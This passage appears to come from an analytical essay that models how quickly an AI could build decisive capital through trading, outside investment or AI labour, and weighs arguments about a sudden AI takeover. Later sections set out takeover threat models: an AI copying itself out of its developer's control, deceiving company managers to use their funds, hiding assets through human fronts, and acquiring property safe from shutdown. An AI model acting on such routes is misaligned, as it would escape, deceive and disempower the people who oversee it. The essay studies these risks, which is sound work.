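Large traders can also lose money quickly. Jane Street lost about $15 billion in July 2026, although its trading revenue for the year still exceeded $40 billion, according to *“AI股神”爆仓拖累，Jane Street7月巨亏150亿，十年来首次单月亏损！*, a Chinese news report from 华尔街见闻. Part of the loss came from its investment in Situational Awareness, a hedge fund founded by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fund had made very high returns in the first half of the year by betting on AI shares. When those shares fell sharply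 in July, lenders demanded more collateral for its highly leveraged positions, and it had to sell most of its share portfolio to Citadel. A predictor with accurate ten-year forecasts can lose its capital in the same way if it borrows too much to survive a bad month.

### When the predictor's own wealth moves the price

Even without trading costs, a predictor's profits shrink as it becomes a large part of the market. The prediction-market model of Beygelzimer and colleagues shows how quickly this happens when all bettors bet full Kelly, take the price as given, and win money only from one another.

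At a price of q, a bettor with a share w of all the money and a forecast of p wants to buy w(p − q)/[q(1 − q)] contracts for each dollar in the market, or to sell if that number is negative. Every buyer needs a seller, so these amounts must sum to zero, which means q must equal the average forecast, weighted by wealth.

Each bettor's share of the money then changes by a factor of p/q if the event happens and (1 − p)/(1 − q) if it doesn't, as after any full Kelly bet. If a bettor's initial share is treated as the prior probability that their forecast is right, Bayes' rule gives the same update. Accurate bettors therefore tend to gain a larger share of the money, which gives their forecasts more weight in the market price.

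Suppose a predictor knows that a coin lands heads 60% of the time, while everyone else believes it is fair. With a thousandth of the money, the predictor hardly affects the price, and its growth rate is 0.0201 per toss. Once it holds half the money, the price of a bet on heads is 55 cents and the growth rate is 0.0051, about a quarter of the early rate. At 90% of the money, the price is 59 cents and the growth rate is about 1% of the early rate. In general, a predictor with a share w of the money grows at about (1 − w)² times its early rate, because the gap between its forecast and the price has shrunk to 1 − w times its original size, and the growth rate is roughly proportional to the square of that gap.

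The ratio of the predictor's wealth to everyone else's grows at a steady average rate. Each head multiplies it by 0.6/0.5 and each tail by 0.4/0.5, whatever the price. Starting with a thousandth of the money, the predictor typically needs 343 tosses to reach half and another 228 to reach 99%. Its wealth slightly less than doubles over those last 228 tosses.

No bettor can own more than all the money, so the predictor's total log gain can never exceed ln(1/starting share). Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that this limit holds for every sequence of forecasts and outcomes, whether or not the other bettors learn from their losses.

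A large predictor can slow the fall in its growth rate by betting less. In the model, a bettor's weight in the price is their wealth times the fraction of Kelly they bet. If the coin predictor holds half the money and switches to half Kelly while the others stay at full Kelly, the price drops from 55 to 53.3 cents. The predictor's growth rate rises from 0.0051 to 0.0067, because the better price more than makes up for the smaller stake.

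How much this limit matters depends on who is on the other side of the bets. If all $333 trillion of the world's financial wealth were in one such market, a predictor with $1 million could in principle double its money 28 times. It would need only 20 doublings to reach $1 trillion. At that point it would own 0.3% of the total and still be growing at over 99% of its early rate.

But most of that money isn't bet against anyone's forecasts. Hedge funds, which do trade on forecasts, had $5.15 trillion at the end of 2025, according to HFR's *GLOBAL HEDGE FUND INDUSTRY CAPITAL SURGES PAST HISTORIC $5 TRILLION MILESTONE* (2026). If they were the only other bettors, a predictor that had won a trillion dollars from them would hold about a fifth of the money, and its capital would grow at about 65% of its early rate. On an exchange where all the other traders together have $10 billion, it could win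 at most $10 billion unless new money arrived.

### Whether better forecasters end up with the money

In the coin market, the most accurate bettor eventually owns almost everything. Economists have studied when this happens in more realistic markets, where investors also spend part of their wealth. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that in complete markets, where people can trade a claim on every possible outcome, each person's beliefs and patience alone determine whether they keep a share of the wealth in the long run.

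How much a predictor spends matters because money spent no longer compounds. If better forecasts add 0.05 a year to its growth rate, but it spends 6% more of its wealth each year than its rivals do, its share of total wealth shrinks. An AI system with very large computing bills could lose share this way while it is small, although its bills need not grow in proportion to its wealth.

Blume and Easley also show that their result can fail in incomplete markets, where some risks cannot be traded. Attitudes to risk can then affect who survives, and the market may not favour the more accurate forecaster.

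*Can artificial intelligence beat the stock market?* (Song and Jain, 2022) applies this kind of analysis to a model in which AI investors predict the future more accurately than traditional investors do. Depending on market characteristics, the AI investors may still go extinct, which in this literature means that their share tends to zero. *Despite Absolute Information Advantages, All Investors Incur Welfare Loss* (2024) also finds that the long-run survival of better-informed investors depends on how biased their information is.

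Small, persistent errors can drive an investor's share of wealth toward zero if a rival doesn't make them. In *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025), an investor who updates by Bayes' rule and initially gives some probability to the true model of the market survives and drives out slower learners. If the true model lies even slightly outside the possibilities the investor considers, or the updating contains small errors, the investor falls behind by a roughly constant amount of log wealth each period. A shortfall of 0.001 in log wealth per bet leaves the investor with about 1/22,000 of the rival's wealth after 10,000 bets.

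These results concern what happens after unlimited time, so they provide little evidence about whether a predictor could reach a trillion dollars within a decade. A predictor could become extremely rich and lose its lead a century later. The results also assume particular rivals, and an AI system with small errors can do well for as long as everyone else's errors are larger.

Competition from other AI systems could matter much sooner. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026) models a market in which trading signals lose their value as more institutions adopt AI. Each institution keeps investing in AI to avoid falling behind, but in equilibrium their combined gain from it is zero.

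The formula for T assumes a constant growth rate, so it underestimates the time needed if the predictor's edge fades. Suppose a predictor starts with $1 million and a growth rate of 2 a year. If that rate holds, it reaches $1 trillion in 6.9 years. If the rate halves every ten years, it needs 9.4 years, and if the rate halves every five years, it needs about 23. If the rate halves every four years, the predictor's typical wealth levels off at about $100 billion.

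### Which inputs matter most

In the table's base case, a predictor starts with $1 million, has a Sharpe ratio of 2, bets full Kelly and aims for $1 trillion. Each of the other cases changes one of these assumptions.

| Change | Years to target with no cap | Years with profit capped at $100 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 | 15 |
| Sharpe ratio of 1 | 28 | 32 |
| Sharpe ratio of 4 | 1.7 | 11 |
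| Starting wealth of $1 billion | 3.5 | 11 |
| Half Kelly | 9.2 | 17 |
| Target of $336 billion (China's military spending) | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Target of $33 trillion (a tenth of world financial wealth) | 8.7 | 335 |

The time needed to build decisive capital depends most on the cap on yearly profit, rising from about seven years with no cap to 104 years with a cap of $10 billion a year. The cap is also the hardest input to estimate, because nobody has seen how much a predictor far better than today's traders could earn.

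The Sharpe ratio is the next most important factor. Raising it from 1 to 4 cuts the wait by a factor of 16 when there is no cap, but only by a factor of about three with a cap of $100 billion. How long the edge lasts matters about as much, because a predictor whose edge fades too fast never reaches the target.

Starting wealth and the Kelly fraction have smaller effects. Starting with a thousand times more wealth shortens the time by about three and a half years in either column, and betting half Kelly lengthens it by roughly two years.

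The target, meaning the amount of money considered decisive, matters least when wealth compounds freely. Raising it about a hundredfold, from China's military budget to a tenth of the world's financial wealth, adds only 2.3 years. With a cap on profit, the time needed grows almost in proportion to the target, and can range from eight years to more than three centuries depending on how much money is considered decisive.

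## Whether slow compounding is an argument against a sudden rise to power

If trading $1 million up to a trillion dollars takes years, an AI system that predicts better than everyone else might seem unable to take the world by surprise. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. To gain decisive power, an AI system would first need decisive capital.
2. It would get that capital mainly by out-predicting markets and reinvesting its profits.
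3. Money made this way can grow only at a limited rate.
4. The limit leaves years in which other people can notice and respond.

If all four premises are true, no AI system could rise to power suddenly, though one might still do so slowly. The mathematics of betting supports only the premise that growth is limited. The other three depend on how AI systems could get money, who is watching them and what power requires.

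### How firm the limit on growth is

The AI's maximum growth rate depends on how well it predicts, so a low limit on prediction would keep that rate low. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who argues for such a limit because uncertainty builds up as one looks further ahead, until extra computing power no longer helps. Share prices may be especially hard to predict. Sotala cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who thought the future value of individual shares had almost no regularities for experts to learn.

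Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but doubts that people are close to them. In one large forecasting tournament, superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than other participants predicted events 100 days ahead, probably without considering vastly more factors. An AI could consider many more, and could research several parts of a question at once. What can be predicted also changes over time; weather forecasting, for example, was mostly guesswork before modern meteorology. Sotala concludes that the limits of prediction hardly constrain AI in practice, and that an AI could plausibly become a dominant actor within days or weeks.

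Trading alone is unlikely to work that fast. Turning $1 million into $1 trillion in 30 days takes a growth rate of 168 a year, which at full Kelly requires a Sharpe ratio of about 18. No theorem rules that out, but other investors would have to lose a trillion dollars in a month, about a fifth of all the money in hedge funds. Even with a gain of 2% every trading day, roughly ten times the growth rate of Renaissance's Medallion fund, reaching $1 trillion would take 2.8 years.

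An AI company could run more copies of a model to find more profitable trades, but so could its competitors. Sotala's timescale of weeks is therefore hard to defend for a fortune made in markets. However, Sotala was writing about AI capabilities in general and did not assume that an AI would rely on trading.

### Catching up with a much richer rival

How long would an AI need to overtake a rival that starts with far more money? Xu and Shulman (2021), in *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, approach the question through an analogy. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.) An employee of a trillion-dollar hedge fund goes rogue with $100 million, a ten-thousandth of the fund's capital. If the employee gains on the fund twofold each year, the time needed to draw level is

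T = ln 10,000 / ln 2 = 9.21/0.693 = 13.3 years

In general, the time to catch up is the logarithm of the ratio of their starting wealth, divided by the difference between their growth rates. Here that difference is 0.693 a year, which is a large assumption. If the fund grows at 0.10 a year, the employee has to grow at 0.79, which requires a Sharpe ratio of about 1.26 at full Kelly. When the employee catches up, each has about $3.8 trillion. The employee would have made about $2 trillion of that in the final year, nearly four times what all hedge funds together made in 2025.

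The post describes the employee as having a "2x higher yearly growth rate", which a commenter called Hoagy read as 10% a year against the fund's 5%. On that reading Hoagy put the wait at 189 years. (The exact figure is 198.)

Xu and Shulman think that comparing the two sums of money understates the employee's position. Much of a hedge fund's value lies in its trading strategies, and an employee who knows them may leave with knowledge worth closer to 10% of the fund's wealth than to 0.01%. At the same rate of catching up, closing a tenfold gap instead of a 10,000-fold one takes 3.3 years.

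Xu and Shulman apply this to an AI that cost a company $1 trillion to train and then copies itself out of the company's control. The company may have between a hundred and a million times more resources than the AI, but the AI is the company's most valuable product. They estimate that a competitor would pay between $50 billion and $1.5 trillion for a copy. For the lower figure, they assume that a monopoly on the AI is worth its training cost, that a second seller halves the total profit, and that the competitor gets a tenth of the market. The upper figure seems too high, because the same steps give $750 billion if a monopoly is worth three times the training cost and the competitor gets half the market.

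The price could also be far lower. Ben Pace, another commenter, objected that two sellers often undercut each other until little profit remains, and Xu replied that he was unsure how the competition would turn out. To earn anything, the AI would have to find a buyer willing to deal with an escaped AI and risk legal action from the company that trained it.

### Capital that doesn't have to compound

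Instead of waiting for a small stake to grow, an AI could, for example, sell what it knows or manage other people's money. Hoagy pointed to BlackRock and other large managers of passive funds, which gathered trillions of dollars from clients with what Hoagy thought was only a small price advantage. If clients gave the AI enough money to make $100 billion a year and let it keep a fifth of the profit, it would have $20 billion of its own after one year. Starting from $1 million, with a growth rate of 2 a year, it would need about five years to make that much.

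Clients would want to see a track record first, but a predictor with a Sharpe ratio of 4 could establish one in about three months. The money would still belong to the clients, who could withdraw it.

The growth limit of S²/2 already allows for borrowing, so borrowing helps less than it might seem to. Lenders can also demand more collateral at the worst moment, as Situational Awareness found.

An AI that can do skilled work might not need to trade. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky estimates that the computing power used to train the first human-level AI could afterwards run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. If 200 million copies each earned $5,000 after costs in that year, they would bring in a trillion dollars. These earnings don't depend on forecasting better than the market, so the Kelly limit doesn't apply to them.

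That many new workers would push wages down, and competing companies would offer AI labour too. But customers already pay a great deal for work done by AI. The Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share* cites the company's prospectus, which reports revenue of $33.24 billion for the first nine months of 2026. That is about $44 billion a year, more than Jane Street's record trading revenue in 2025, although Anthropic has to pay its costs out of it.

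Investors supply even more. Anthropic received about $91.6 billion from its stock-market listing in November and $26.0 billion from a private sale of shares to seven technology companies, before fees (Anthropic, 2026). It had raised $65 billion in May. SpaceX raised $85.7 billion in its listing in June. A trader who started with $1 million and grew it at a rate of 2 a year would need nearly six years to match the $117.6 billion that Anthropic raised in November.

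An AI system that could direct the money of such a company would therefore skip most of the compounding. Starting from $117.6 billion, a predictor with a growth rate of 2 a year reaches a trillion dollars in 13 months if markets can absorb its trades. If markets limit its profit to $100 billion a year, it still needs almost nine years, because outside capital gets it to that limit sooner but doesn't raise the limit.

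Xu and Shulman expected investors who saw AGI coming to spend so much on it that the market for AGI would make up a moderate fraction of the world's wealth. Investors have moved some way in that direction. Anthropic was worth $1.3 trillion after its first day of public trading (Bhuiyan, 2026, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*), and Reuters reported a valuation of $1.25 trillion for OpenAI, its main competitor (*OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*, 2026). Together the two companies are worth about 0.8% of the world's financial wealth.

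Investors also bargain over a company's valuation. *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had first sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion. The money raised belongs to the companies, whose managers and directors decide how to spend it. An AI system inside one of these companies would have to persuade or deceive those people before it could use the money for its own purposes.

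Theft and market manipulation could bring in money faster than honest forecasting. In simulations that the financial economist Itay Goldstein (2026) presented at a European Central Bank forum, AI traders learned to earn more than competition would normally allow, which reduced market quality.

The premise that an AI would get rich mainly by out-predicting markets is therefore weak. It fits an AI working alone with a small stake, but an AI that many people want to hire or invest in has quicker sources of money.

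### Whether others would notice and respond

A defender of the argument can reply that each of these lawful routes is visible and that other people can block it. Before Anthropic could sell shares to the public, it had to publish a prospectus and wait for the Securities and Exchange Commission to declare its registration effective. It also named the seven companies that bought shares privately. Clients and lenders ask questions too. An AI also cannot open an account in its own name. In *AI rights for human safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026), a law professor and a philosopher, propose giving AIs the rights that corporations already have to make contracts, hold property and bring claims for damages. Until that happens, a person or company has to own whatever an AI earns.

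*A critique of AI takeover scenarios*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that if an AI relied on money, governments could freeze its assets and obstruct its transfers. If it escaped their reach by controlling its own territory, they could impose blockades and sanctions.

Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts they would be enough. In civil wars and revolutions, people can quickly go from peace to fighting once they see a chance to win together. Human allies could officially own an AI's property, which would make that property hard for the authorities to detect. Even if the authorities noticed something, they might not understand how large the threat was.

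People who notice a growing fortune also may not want to stop it. Anthropic's value publicly passed a trillion dollars, and investors responded by buying shares. An AI with its own aims could obey the law while it was weak, and officials would have no obvious reason to act against a profitable, law-abiding business.

Others would also have less time to respond than the predictor spends compounding, because a small fortune attracts little attention. A predictor that grows from $1 million to $1 trillion in 6.9 years has only about $1 billion halfway through that time. The table shows how long others would have if they noticed it at $10 billion or $100 billion.

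| Sharpe ratio, at full Kelly | From $10 billion to $1 trillion | From $100 billion to $1 trillion | From $10 billion, with profit capped at $100 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 years | 4.6 years | 14 years |
| 2 | 2.3 years | 14 months | 10 years |
| 4 | 7 months | 3.5 months | 10 years |

A regulator can freeze an account in days, but a legislature may need more than a year to pass a new law. The argument assumes that people would have years to respond. Without a cap on profit, that is false for the best predictors, and true for weaker predictors only if people notice early. With a profit cap of $100 billion a year, people have about a decade to respond in every case.

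Turning money into military power would take more time. The forum critique points out that the F-35 fighter took about fifteen years from initial design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford took about ten years to build and fit out. It argues that even a very intelligent AI would need years of experiments and construction before it had new weapons. A commenter replied that a society of AIs would think and communicate much faster than people do, and so would accumulate ideas faster. That reply is stronger for design than for construction, which also depends on materials, machines and testing.

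### Power that does not start with money

Several commenters on Xu and Shulman's post rejected the remaining premise, that decisive power requires decisive capital. Donald Hobson objected to treating "resources" as a quantity that an agent owns and can increase only by slow reinvestment. A company's money can end up serving someone else while remaining in the company's name, and a crucial invention might need only insight and ordinary laboratory equipment. Oliver Habryka, who selected the post for wider attention on the forum, also had doubts about analysing AI mainly in terms of who owns material resources.

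Daniel Kokotajlo cited Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque, three conquerors from the same small part of the world who defeated much larger societies within a generation. He argued that one could have been lucky, but that luck is a less likely explanation for three. The comparison has limits, since Cortés had many thousands of local allies and a smallpox epidemic weakened his opponents. Still, he defeated the Aztec empire without first becoming richer than it.

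Kokotajlo also questioned how useful the richer side's money would be. In Xu and Shulman's scenario, the company still depends on its own copy of the escaped AI. If that copy refuses to cooperate or secretly works against the company, 10,000 times more money may not help much.

Karnofsky describes a route to power in which money is secondary. Companies would run huge numbers of AI systems for profit, and would give them a growing part in business decisions and perhaps control of robots and military equipment. The first developer could run several hundred million copies, which Karnofsky compares to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. If those systems could coordinate and shared aims that conflicted with people's, they would already hold much of the power they needed. Karnofsky sets aside whether AI systems would come to have such aims, and asks only whether they could win.

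People could still try to switch off the servers, so in Karnofsky's account the AIs need some property where they are safe from shutdown, though a "relatively modest amount" could be enough. They might buy it with money from trading or research. If it cost $1 billion, which is only an assumption, a predictor with $1 million and a Sharpe ratio of 2 could earn the money in about three and a half years. Anthropic raised more than $100 billion in November 2026.

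According to the forum critique, an AI probably could not command people so easily. Napoleon and Genghis Khan won followers through personal presence and a record of success, and the critique argues that an AI communicating by text or video would struggle to inspire the same loyalty. Bribes and threats would be a poor substitute, and a human front man could turn against the AI.

This objection is strongest against an AI that has to recruit supporters from scratch. It is weaker if companies and governments have already put AI systems in charge of important work, because their staff would be used to acting on those systems' recommendations. The speed of a rise to power would then depend on how quickly people handed over that work, which the Kelly limit does not restrict.
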